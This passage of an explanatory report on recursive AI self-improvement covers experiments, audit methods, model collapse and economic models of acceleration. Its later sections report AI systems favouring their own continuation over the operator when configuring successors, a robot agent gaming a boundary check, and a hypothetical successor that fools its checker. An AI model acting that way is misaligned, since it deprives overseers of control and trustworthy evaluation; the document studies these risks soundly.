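| Competition leaderboard | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The system's final score ranked 8th of about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, one point behind the best human entry's 0.87. The gain was modest for several weeks on clusters of expensive chips, though even the top scores on this leaderboard were not much higher.

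In the third round, the agents found out how to teach one type of puzzle the model was weak at, which raised the internal test score to a record but barely moved the leaderboard score. The planning agent concluded that the internal test was no longer a good guide. For the fourth round, it requested and received changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score.

Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery by the system. It is certainly better than the behaviour of the agents Turing Post describes, which seldom abandoned a poor strategy. But the planning agent worked under fixed rules, written by people, which made the leaderboard authoritative and defined a gap between the two scores as useful information. The agent applied these rules sensibly but did not have to work them out. There was also only one campaign, and the last step, from 0.85 to 0.86, is small enough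 that luck may have played a part.

By design, the agents that did the training kept no memory from one round to the next. In an earlier design, specialised agents handed unfinished work to one another. That failed because accidental differences accumulated along with the intended changes, until nobody could tell which change had helped. Starting afresh from the same program kept the results comparable. Over four rounds, a written plan evidently substituted well enough for lasting memory.

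This design also means that no round built directly on the previous round's winning model. Earlier gains reached later rounds only through the plan, and the improved Nemotron was never used as a builder. Shi and colleagues have since run the system on models with 120 and 550 billion weights. They had no human results to compare with at those sizes, so those runs are evidence only that the system can handle larger models.

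### Training the improver

The agents at Amazon improved another model while their own weights stayed the same. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from the company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, reports an attempt to train the agent that does the improving. The agent's task is machine learning engineering. It receives data and a goal, such as identifying a plant from its leaf, and writes a program that trains a suitable model.

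The agent can draft a program, improve one, debug one, or combine two into a new one. The researchers assembled 5,758 practice tasks with automatic scoring, many of them from the competition site Kaggle. They trained an open Qwen model with 35 billion weights on these four operations, raising the probability of programs that scored well. SEAL, the method in which a model learned to write its own training material, also changed the improver's weights, but it was meant to help the model absorb new texts.

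In the leaf task, for example, the trained model first repaired two faulty programs, one that used images and one that used tables of measurements. It then combined them, and on its 45th step it replaced the image-processing part with a stronger one, which produced the largest improvement of the run. The final program would have earned a bronze medal in the original competition.

On 22 such competitions, with 12 hours for each on a single gaming graphics card, the original Qwen model won medals in 39.4 per cent of attempts and the trained model in 60.6 per cent, using the same harness. With a better search procedure, the trained model reached 71.2 per cent, close to the 72.7 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol got in OpenAI's own harness. Training also improved results on a different benchmark, where the share of tasks on which the model matched the best known result rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

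So training can make a model better at building other models. But the models it builds are specialised for tasks like recognising leaves or birdsong. It hasn't trained a language model to replace itself, and people designed the process that trained it. The paper calls its method a step towards recursive self-improvement, which would require each improved system to improve the process that produces its successors.

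*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a source of practice tasks that are closer to that goal because they involve post-training itself. Developers can record agents working on these tasks and use the records to train a model that is better at training language models.

### A research project with a measurable gap

In the experiments above, people told the agents what kind of thing to change. Anthropic's study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one left that open. The agents worked in parallel and shared their findings. Anthropic measured their progress as

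share of the gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 60 and 80 per cent. Closing 23 per cent of the gap, as the human researchers did, would then mean a score of 64.6 per cent, and closing 97 per cent, as the agents did, would mean 79.4 per cent.

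The agents worked a combined 800 hours, ten times the 80 or so that two people put in during a normal week. Still, they found a much better training method than the humans had, which goes beyond speeding up code or adjusting a known recipe. But the method wasn't ready for use in building the next Claude, because it didn't transfer cleanly to models of that size.

### Whether a missing capability appeared

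No AI system in these experiments designed and trained a model that gained lasting memory or continual learning. The hyperagents came closest, but they added a memory to the harness around an unchanged model. When agents changed a model's weights, they were teaching it skills such as mathematics, logic puzzles and function calling, which developers already know how to teach.

Researchers could use the same methods to test the missing step. They could give an agent a small raw model and ten hours on one chip, as in PostTrainBench, and ask it to develop a way to update the model without making it forget what it has already learned. The score could be the share of questions about O'Neill and colleagues' first nineteen facts that the model still answers correctly after learning the twentieth. Success would be the first direct evidence that a model with fixed weights can build one that learns,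 though only for a small model and a few facts.

The table compares the experiments. People set the goal and the final test in every one of them.

| Experiment | What changed | Rounds | Gain | Effect on abilities | Did the result build the next version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Harness | 80 | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified | Coding grew | Yes |
| Hyperagents | Harness, including the improver's method | 100 | 0.06 to 0.37 on robot rewards | Several skills grew, and a memory appeared in the harness | Yes |
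| Recursa | Store of knowledge | Up to 5 | 30% to 55% and 35% to 46% on legal tasks | Legal research grew | Partly, since the model used its revised notes |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms | Many trials in each search | A faster way to multiply matrices, among others | No change to the system itself | No |
| Anthropic's training-code task | Training code | One exercise per model | 3 times as fast (2025) to 52 times (2026) | Coding grew between models | No |
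| PostTrainBench | Weights of small models | One run of ten hours | 4.5% to 36.5% for Qwen3-4B, against 44.8% for Alibaba's version | Known skills appeared in a raw model | No |
| A-Evolve-Training | Weights of a 30-billion-weight model | 4 | 0.80 to 0.86 on the leaderboard | Puzzle-solving grew | No, only the plan carried over |
| Frontis-MA1 | Weights of the improver | One generation | 39% to 61% of medals | Machine learning engineering grew | No, it built other kinds of model |
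| Anthropic's supervision study | Training method | 800 agent-hours | 97% of the gap, against 23% for people | A better way to use weak supervision | No |

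## Telling a better model from a better builder of models

In the experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents, improved agents built the next agents, and scores rose over many rounds. That rise alone doesn't show that the agents were becoming better builders. Scores would also rise if every agent were equally good at building and each added one more useful feature, and they can rise even when nothing has improved.

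A seed AI's chain of successors continues only if they stay good at making further improvements. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes five claims that researchers make about self-improving systems and matches each to the evidence it needs. Most of that evidence comes from audits, which test a system using tasks and a grader that were not used to choose its changes.

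| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Better product: the final system beats the first | An audit of both systems with equal budgets | A higher score on the tasks that guided the changes |
| Accumulation: gains build up over the rounds | Audits of the versions kept along the way | An audit of the final version only |
| Repeatability: the process works again from the same start | Audits of at least two complete runs | Several tests of one finished system |
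| Better improver: later versions are better at making improvements | A swap test, explained below | A better final product, or an improver that can edit itself |
| Compounding: the improver's advantage keeps growing | A series of swap tests with growing gains, and the total cost | A few rounds in which scores accelerate |

A process can satisfy some of these claims without the others. An improver that never changes may reliably produce better products, and many useful systems work this way. A process may also improve its product overall without improving it in every round. DataFoundry, a system that prepares training data, did best after two rounds, and a third lowered its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3.

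### A rising score without any improvement

Suppose a system proposes 99 changes to itself, none of which affects its true ability. Each version's measured score includes some random error, and the system keeps a change whenever the new score beats the best so far.

The first proposal has a one in two chance of beating the original. The system keeps the next one only if its score is the highest of three, which has a chance of one in three, and so on up to the last, which has to be the highest of 100. The expected number of accepted changes is

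1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The final version therefore has the highest of 100 random scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, that score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the original's. For example, if every version has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks, the standard deviation is 5 points. The reported score would then rise from about 50 to between 62 and 63 per cent. In an audit on new tasks, the average gain would be zero.

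This false gain depends on how many candidates the system scores. It would accept about 6.5 of 1,000 useless proposals. Real systems usually produce a smaller false gain than the formula predicts, because similar versions tend to get lucky or unlucky on the same tasks. If their errors were identical, the system would accept no useless changes.

There is some evidence of the effect in practice. When 23 of the best candidates from Athanor, a system that trains language models, were retested, 19 had a first score higher than the average of their later ones.

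Researchers can measure the false gain directly by running the same process with shuffled feedback, so that it can't learn from its results. They can also use a stricter rule for accepting changes. In one set of experiments that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, existing methods wrongly accepted up to 20.7 per cent of changes, while a rule that accounts for repeated use of the same test wrongly accepted none.

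In other cases the product does improve, but by much less than the development score suggests. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised its score from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on the 60 coding tasks that guided its changes. It gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two sets of tasks it had not used.

### Graders that share a mistake

New tasks don't solve the problem if the audit's grader makes the same mistakes as the grader that guided the changes. In one self-play study, a model's own judge accepted 72 per cent of its answers at first and 94 per cent later, while the share that was correct stayed at 20 per cent. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so an audit by a different company's model might have reported an improvement when there was none.

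Chen, Zhu and Zheng express this as a formula. Let b be the amount by which the first grader overrates a system, and let λ be the fraction of that bias that the audit's grader shares. On average,

audited gain − true gain = λ × (b for the final system − b for the first system)

If the first grader overrates the system by 20 points more at the end than at the start, and the audit's grader shares half of this bias (λ = 0.5), the audit overstates the gain by 10 points. With an unrelated grader, λ is zero and this error disappears. To estimate λ, researchers need a reference whose mistakes are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that checks the answers or a panel of experts.

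Careful checks can also miss what people care about. A robotics project accepted a new skill only after it had passed replays, paired trials in new scenes and a held-out task, yet the robot never succeeded at the target task in 123 rounds. The test for reaching an object used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on its surface.

No automatic check can recognise every improvement, as the results on self-rewriting programs already implied. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a successor that runs the checker on itself, then behaves badly if the checker accepts it and well if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong either way. Adding randomness to the checker doesn't help.

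Engineers can avoid this by limiting how long each test runs and how many candidates they consider. A program can then test every candidate and pick one that scores higher on the limited test. But Moser and colleagues construct a chain of successors in which each scores higher than the last but is worse by the true standard. They don't claim that real chains usually behave like this. Still, a builder can't rely on the same limited test forever, even if many generations have passed it.

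### The swap test

Even with perfect audits, it would be hard to tell whether an improver had become better. The improver and the system it works on usually change together, so a large gain in a late round may come from a better improver or from a system that has become easier to improve.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver, good or bad, raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. B might know all the answers but write them in the wrong format, while A knows very little. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one seems better by 0.7, although the two improvers are equally good. The first hyperagent had a formatting problem like B's.

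A swap test removes the ambiguity:

1. Save an earlier and a later version of the improver.
2. Give each an identical copy of the same starting system and the same budget.
3. Audit the successors they produce and compare the gains.

The example of A and B shows that it is not enough for two starting systems to have equal scores. It is also better to repeat the test from several starting systems, because an improver may do well with some and poorly with others.

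*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports such a test. The original improver worked on one copy of a released system, and an updated improver worked on another. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9, which is good evidence that the update helped, at least from that starting point.

Other swap tests had less clear results. STOP, a 2024 system that rewrites its own code-improving program, produced a better improver when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, two weaker models. AIDE², a system of research agents, discovered an agent that its developers compared with one designed by people. After three runs each, the two agents reached 0.780 and 0.782, which the developers called inconclusive.

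Many researchers instead compare a complete run in which the improver can change with one in which it can't, as the Darwin Gödel Machine paper does. This tests whether letting the improver change helps. But the improvers in the two runs are soon working on different systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate how good the later improver is.

Anthropic's exercise in speeding up training code is close to a swap test for language models, because every model starts with the same code. But it would be evidence of a seed only if the earlier model had also built the later one, and people did much of the work of creating the later Claude models.

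### How often researchers run these tests

Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched an archive of preprints for papers that mention recursive self-improvement and found 114 studies that had built and tested an improving system. Of these, 90 called their own system recursively self-improving. The table gives the share of those 90 that reported each kind of evidence:

| Evidence | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
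| Any test beyond the tasks that guided the changes | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| A test on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| A comparison with another way to spend the same budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Audits of two or more complete runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Audits across rounds, among studies that claimed accumulation | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| A swap test with equal budgets, among studies that claimed a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

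The gap between 90 and 60 per cent comes mostly from studies that used their final test to make some choice, such as which version to report. Each such choice is another chance to pick a result that scored well by luck. Complete reruns are probably rare because they are expensive, especially when each run trains a model.

Cost explains less about why the swap tests are missing. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 ran some related comparison, and 22 of those favoured the new method. Most researchers had therefore paid for a comparison, but usually one that tested something else. More experiments of the same design wouldn't show whether the new improvers are better.

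These figures depend partly on an AI assistant, which read every paper and proposed the classifications. To check it, a person independently classified a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which answers were the AI's, and agreed with the person on 174 of them. Of the 22 sampled studies that called their own system recursively self-improving, only 45 per cent used properly separate test tasks and 14 per cent audited repeated runs.

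The main census therefore probably overcounts, particularly studies that used separate test tasks. Nobody checked most of its classifications by hand. The sample is small, though, so its percentages are also rough. The count of 4 in 26 is more reliable, because an independent coder reviewed all the studies that claimed a better improver.

The rule for what counts as a swap test excluded Hyperagents, which was not one of the 26, because its main transfer experiment transferred both the improver and the part that does tasks. That seems a little too strict, since Zhang and colleagues also transferred the improver alone and got nearly the same gain.

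The census covers only what researchers reported, so a process may be repeatable even if its study reports no rerun. It also leaves out papers that don't use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and anything companies keep private. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 20 well-known systems, mostly from outside their search, to see whether older work was any better. Researchers claimed a better improver for eight of them, but they compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points only for STOP.

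### Training on a model's own output

A model can write its successor's training material in almost unlimited amounts. But if the successor only learns to imitate that material, nothing makes it better than the model that wrote it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, derive this from the usual training objective. If Q is the old model's distribution of outputs and R is the successor's, the expected training loss is

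H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how varied the old model's outputs are, and the successor can't change it. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q, and is zero only when they are identical. Training therefore reaches its best possible result when the successor is an exact copy.

A successor trained on a limited amount of material will probably be worse than a copy. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's proofs use an unusual method and its successor learns only from a sample of 100 proofs. The chance that no proof in the sample uses the method is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A successor that exactly imitates a sample without the method will never use it, and neither will any later model in the chain.

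Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse. In a simple mathematical version, each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the previous one. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. With samples of 100, about 13 per cent of the original diversity would remain after 200 generations. A widely cited 2024 paper in *Nature* reported a similar loss of rare outputs when researchers trained successive models on the output of earlier ones.

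*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats collapse as a separate obstacle from weak self-knowledge, because it would affect even a system that understood itself perfectly. But the result applies only to chains that replace old data with their own output. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu describe several ways to prevent collapse, such as mixing in real data and controlling which outputs a model learns from. They conclude that closed loops degrade but that practical systems don't have to use them. Nobody knows how little outside information would be enough to prevent collapse.

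Zenil argued in January 2026 that self-training must degenerate if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero. In the later version, Zenil and colleagues withdraw that claim as too strong. In their model, each generation takes a share α of its data from the real world and the rest from its predecessor, which multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. Whether the error disappears depends on the total amount of correction over all generations, so small contributions can be enough if they add up. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error shrinks towards zero, but with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it never falls below half its initial value.

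Zenil and colleagues' remaining conclusion is that a chain of models needs some standard besides agreement with its own earlier output. The standard doesn't have to come from people. A chess program can learn almost entirely from its own games because the rules determine who won, and a theorem prover can learn from its own proofs because a checker rejects invalid ones. Zenil and colleagues also want improving systems to build and test explicit models, such as programs or equations. They accept that a neural network can do this, and consider Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra better candidates because these systems are no longer purely statistical language models. Their argument therefore counts against pure self-imitation but leaves open whether a reasoning model with tools could start recursive self-improvement.

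### How good the available checks are

Some outside standards are much more reliable than others. Chen, Wang and Qu rank them as follows, starting with the most reliable:

- **Formal proof.** A proof checker accepts a result only if every step follows from the rules.
- **Running the program.** Tests and measurements catch many errors, but a program can pass them and still be wrong.
- **Learned judges.** A model trained or instructed to grade work can assess almost anything, but makes mistakes that the system under test can learn to exploit.
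- **Self-assessment.** The system relies on its own confidence or on whether its answers agree with one another.

The survey found that systems with stronger checks tended to show stronger self-improvement. It describes this as an observed pattern, not a measured law. Tasks with good checks may also be easier to improve on for other reasons, such as experiments that need fewer resources.

One study gives more direct evidence about the bottom of the ranking. Researchers had models from three companies criticise and revise their own work for ten rounds without any outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, and the models mostly reworded earlier text. After a single outside check in the third round, their revisions added more new information again. The check would probably not have made such a difference if the revisions had shrunk only because the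 answers were already good.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* reports that 69 per cent of 45 self-improving systems worked towards targets a machine can check, such as tests or known answers. Most of the evidence for self-improvement therefore comes from the tasks where it should be easiest. A builder trying to add a missing capability may have only a learned judge, or may have to invent a better test first.

### Checking a memory the builder doesn't have

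A builder without lasting memory can still use a short script to check whether its successor recalls facts, much as a colour-blind engineer can test a colour printer with a measuring instrument.

Recalling facts is useful only if it improves later work. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes PAST-Bench, which tests whether stored experience helps an agent in later episodes. In many of the benchmark's scenarios, turning memory on doesn't help. Testers can measure the benefit of memory by giving the same successor the same series of tasks with and without it, but this is too slow for year-long research projects.

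Finished projects could provide a faster test. Testers could give the successor a project's records in order, stop at October, and ask whether an idea that failed in February deserves another try. The testers would already know that the idea had failed because of a faulty data file. A builder could run hundreds of these tests in a day and check the answers against what happened instead of relying on another model's opinion.

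But when a successor follows the records of an old project, its decisions don't affect what happens next. The records also come from agents without lasting memory, so they leave out anything that only an agent with a memory would have noticed. If the builder tries hundreds of memory designs on the same few projects, it will tend to pick one that did well by luck, so the testers have to reserve some projects for the audit.

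A language model would be a risky judge of a successor's memory. If it doesn't know what happened last spring, it can only assess whether the successor's account sounds plausible, so a successor that invented convincing memories would score well. The judge needs the original log to check the account against.

A log is less useful for testing intuition like that of Aschenbrenner's senior researcher. The successor could instead predict the results of experiments it hasn't seen, and a program could compare its predictions with the actual results. This wouldn't cover everything that makes a good researcher, but it would let software check part of an unspoken skill.

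With a partial seed, people could choose the reserved projects and keep them from the builder. A strict seed would have to do this itself, and it would be under pressure to use the reserved projects whenever progress stalled. *Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that a score stops being evidence once an agent can edit the program that calculates it. A separate program with fixed rules could guard the test until the successors outgrew the test and somebody had to write a harder one.

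### Whether the successor follows the operator

A successor could pass every test of memory and programming and still not be what its operator asked for. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested how models decide whom a successor will follow. They trained separate versions of five open models to identify with different things, such as their weights or their goal. For each identity, they used 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to and when it would cease to exist, but expressed no wishes or intentions.

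In the main scenario, a model has developed a much more capable successor and will soon retire. It can make the successor its own continuation, make it obey the old model before the operator, or make it follow the operator. The table gives average choices across the five models:

| What the model identifies with | Continues the old model | Obeys the old model first | Follows the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
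| No trained identity | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| The running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Its model family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

A more capable successor can't have the same weights as its predecessor or be the same running process, but it can belong to the same family or share a goal. Hao and Ho conclude that models favour continuation when the successor could count as another version of themselves.

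In another scenario, the models chose training material for a successor. They could keep the material split equally among six identities or raise one identity's share to half. The trained models chose to raise their own identity's share in 67 to 88 per cent of answers, depending on which identity they had. The definition of the family identity included successors, but the training included no stated preference about what a successor should be like.

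The models made all of these choices by answering written questions with fixed options. They had no tools and no real successor to configure, and a model that has both may act differently. The researchers trained each version only once. Continuation was one of the options offered, so choosing it wasn't the same as secretly disobeying.

The 96 per cent for the original models is reassuring within the same limits. But in a further scenario, where those models were asked what to preserve and following the operator wasn't an option, they kept their own preferences in the successor 98 per cent of the time. To find out what a real builder had passed on, testers would have to compare the successor's training material and settings with the operator's instructions, and test how the successor behaves when those instructions conflict with its predecessor's preferences.

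## Whether the improvements compound, and what forecasters expect

If a forgetful model built a successor that remembers, passes its audits and follows its operator, that would be only one step of recursive self-improvement. Researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so the next successor is harder to build. If each generation gets better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder, progress speeds up by itself. Otherwise it slows down, unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

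### The return on research effort

Economists study this race with Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, which relates research effort to the progress it produces. One measure of progress in AI is software efficiency, which doubles if a new training method produces the same ability with half the computing power.

The central number in the model is the return to research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. The return is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*). Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this measure in a 2025 Forethought report on whether automated AI research would cause an intelligence explosion through better software alone.

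Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that each doubling of efficiency lets the laboratory run twice as many AI researchers. Effort here means all the research done so far. With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers share it, so it takes the same time. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three go as follows:

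| Return | Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months for the first four doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15 years |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 2.6 years |

With a return below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If the return is 2, the doublings speed up so quickly that infinitely many would fit into the first 41 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. No real process can reach infinity, so the return would have to fall at some point.

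To estimate the return, Cunningham and colleagues compare how fast efficiency and research effort have grown. They assume both have tripled every year, which gives a return of 1, exactly on the boundary. Other researchers' estimates of efficiency growth range from a factor of 1.5 per year for pre-training small models to a factor of 10 per year for the whole training process. If research effort still tripled every year, those estimates would give returns from 0.4 to 2.1. Ho and Whitfill think flawed data and models are the main reason experts disagree about a software intelligence explosion.

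### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

The table assumed that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the present, when AI does only part of it. They ask whether AI would speed up its own progress if the supply of human researchers and chips stopped growing, and call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

(return to research) × (gain in research productivity from better models) × (gain in models from better algorithms) > 1

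Each factor compares percentage changes. They measure how good a model is with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, those 4.5 points must make research at least twice as productive, or roughly 15 per cent more productive per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it from Opus 4.7 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

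Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively found that AI made programmers any faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive rather than twice as productive, so they conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

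They think even 9 per cent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4 per cent per point. And engineers who work four times as fast don't produce four times as much research if they have to wait for the same chips.

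However, the rate may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 9 points, the current rate would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the rate is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year while effort tripled, the return is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent. That is below their estimate of the actual rate, so changing this one disputed number would reverse their conclusion.

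A recent change at OpenAI could lower the estimate. In July 2026, the company reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently finds these models useful, but if total research effort is now growing more than threefold a year and efficiency is growing threefold or less, the return is below 1.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also finds that AI makes researchers more productive, but probably not enough to explain how good Claude Mythos Preview was. In an internal survey of 18 researchers, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

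### Gain, hardness and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold from a model of how a small improvement spreads through later generations. His "reproduction number" resembles the one that epidemiologists use, in which a disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case:

R = (a × χ) / σ

- The gain, a, is how strongly a small improvement in AI would raise the productivity of later research if the laboratory could use all of it.
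- The closure, χ, is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, training and release, and so reaches a successor.
- The hardness, σ, is how quickly further progress gets more difficult as AI gets better.

For example, suppose the gain is 3 and the hardness is 2. If half of the gain gets through, R is 0.75. Each improvement then leads to one three-quarters as large in the next generation, so the effect dies away. If 90 per cent gets through, R is 1.35, and after four generations the effect is more than three times its original size.

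A laboratory can get above 1 without a strict seed. Closure can be high if its staff quickly check and adopt what the AI produces, and even a fully autonomous system has low closure if its results keep failing their tests. Weak memory probably reduces closure, because lessons that don't reach the successor can't help it build the next one. In the earlier example of a chain of models, only 48 per cent of the lessons got through.

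The model also includes a delay between an improvement and its effect on research. Even with unlimited copies of the AI researcher, the effect can multiply by R only once per delay. If R is 1.35 and the delay is six months, the effect takes about 14 months to double. With a delay of one month, it would take a little over two months.

Long training runs therefore limit how fast a chain of successors can accelerate. Builders can shorten the delay by updating an existing model instead of training a new one, or by changing only the harness. Improvements to the harness may run out early, though.

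More staff and more chips speed up research, but in Burtsev's basic model they don't change R, because the laboratory also uses up the easy improvements faster. A laboratory can therefore make rapid progress with R below 1. It can also pass the threshold without anyone noticing, because the acceleration is very slow at first. Researchers can't tell from a rising benchmark score whether a laboratory has passed the threshold. They would have to measure whether each improvement helps more with the next, for instance with a series of swap tests.

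Hardness increases as a line of research nears its limits, so even if a chain takes off, R eventually falls below 1 again. A new architecture or training method can then open up more room. In an illustrative example, Burtsev places human-level AI halfway to the limit of the current approach, and superintelligence, which greatly exceeds human ability, 80 per cent of the way. He assumes that without any help from AI, human-level AI would arrive in 2050, 24 years after the start, to agree broadly with expert surveys. The table shows what happens as the gain increases, and its second column applies his formula for R to each case.

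| Gain | Highest value of R | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev stresses that these are not forecasts. Nobody has measured the gain or the hardness, and he chose the values to produce different outcomes. Still, with a gain of 3, human-level AI arrives in about half the time, even though R rises only slightly and temporarily above 1. With a gain of 0.5, R never comes close to 1, but the later stage is still 19 years shorter. A partial seed could therefore bring progress forward by years without starting a self-sustaining acceleration.

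Laboratories also learn from one another through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose two identical laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their combined R is 1.1, so together they pass a threshold that neither passes alone. In Burtsev's examples, a group of laboratories that exchange ideas freely goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for a secretive group that puts in more effort. Those settings are also invented, but they illustrate how the seed might be a whole industry. If one company's model found a way to learn continually, the next improvement could come from a competitor's model.

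### One step left to people

Research can't speed up indefinitely if one step stays slow. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can take over everything except 10 days in which people decide what to try and judge the results. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, or 5.3 times as fast overall. Even if AI does its part instantly, those 10 days remain, so the project can never go more than 10 times as fast.

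In general, if people do a share h of the work and AI does the rest s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

| Share left to people | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The first row shows Aschenbrenner's example of a job that is 70 per cent automated. Making the AI another ten times faster hardly speeds up the job, but automating most of the remaining work speeds it up a lot.

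The share of the work left to people can shrink, however. Staff who no longer write code can all work on the remaining step. If that shortens it from 10 days to 5, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 times. A successor may also learn to do the step. And people can spend less time on it by approving proposals they haven't fully understood, as Conitzer fears, in which case the laboratory would move faster by giving up some control.

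Cunningham and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to algorithms. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the other still uses as much as before, so overall efficiency not quite doubles. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast.

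They therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves some parts of the process and then stalls until it can improve the others. The first spurts should come where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster. Testing architectures takes more. If continual learning needs a new architecture, it could be one of the parts that lag.

An acceleration could also be confined to a few abilities. The loop needs only those that help to find better algorithms, so AI could become superhuman at optimising code while remaining poor at learning in unfamiliar surroundings. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that a narrow system might overcome this limit if, while being used to raise a benchmark score, it discovered an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates its own weights in use. This is another form of the builder argument, and they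 don't estimate how likely such a discovery is.

### Chips and money

Experiments take far more computing power than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. If a laboratory suddenly had a million AI researchers, they would all compete for the same chips.

How much this would slow them depends on whether careful thought can replace some of the experiments. Two of Cunningham's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to measure this, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

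Better software may also need more chips to be of any use. One analysis found that algorithmic progress has been faster for frontier models than for small ones, at 2.5 and 1.5 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what this could mean:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until somebody supplies more chips. In such a world, a seed with a fixed cluster would soon stop improving.

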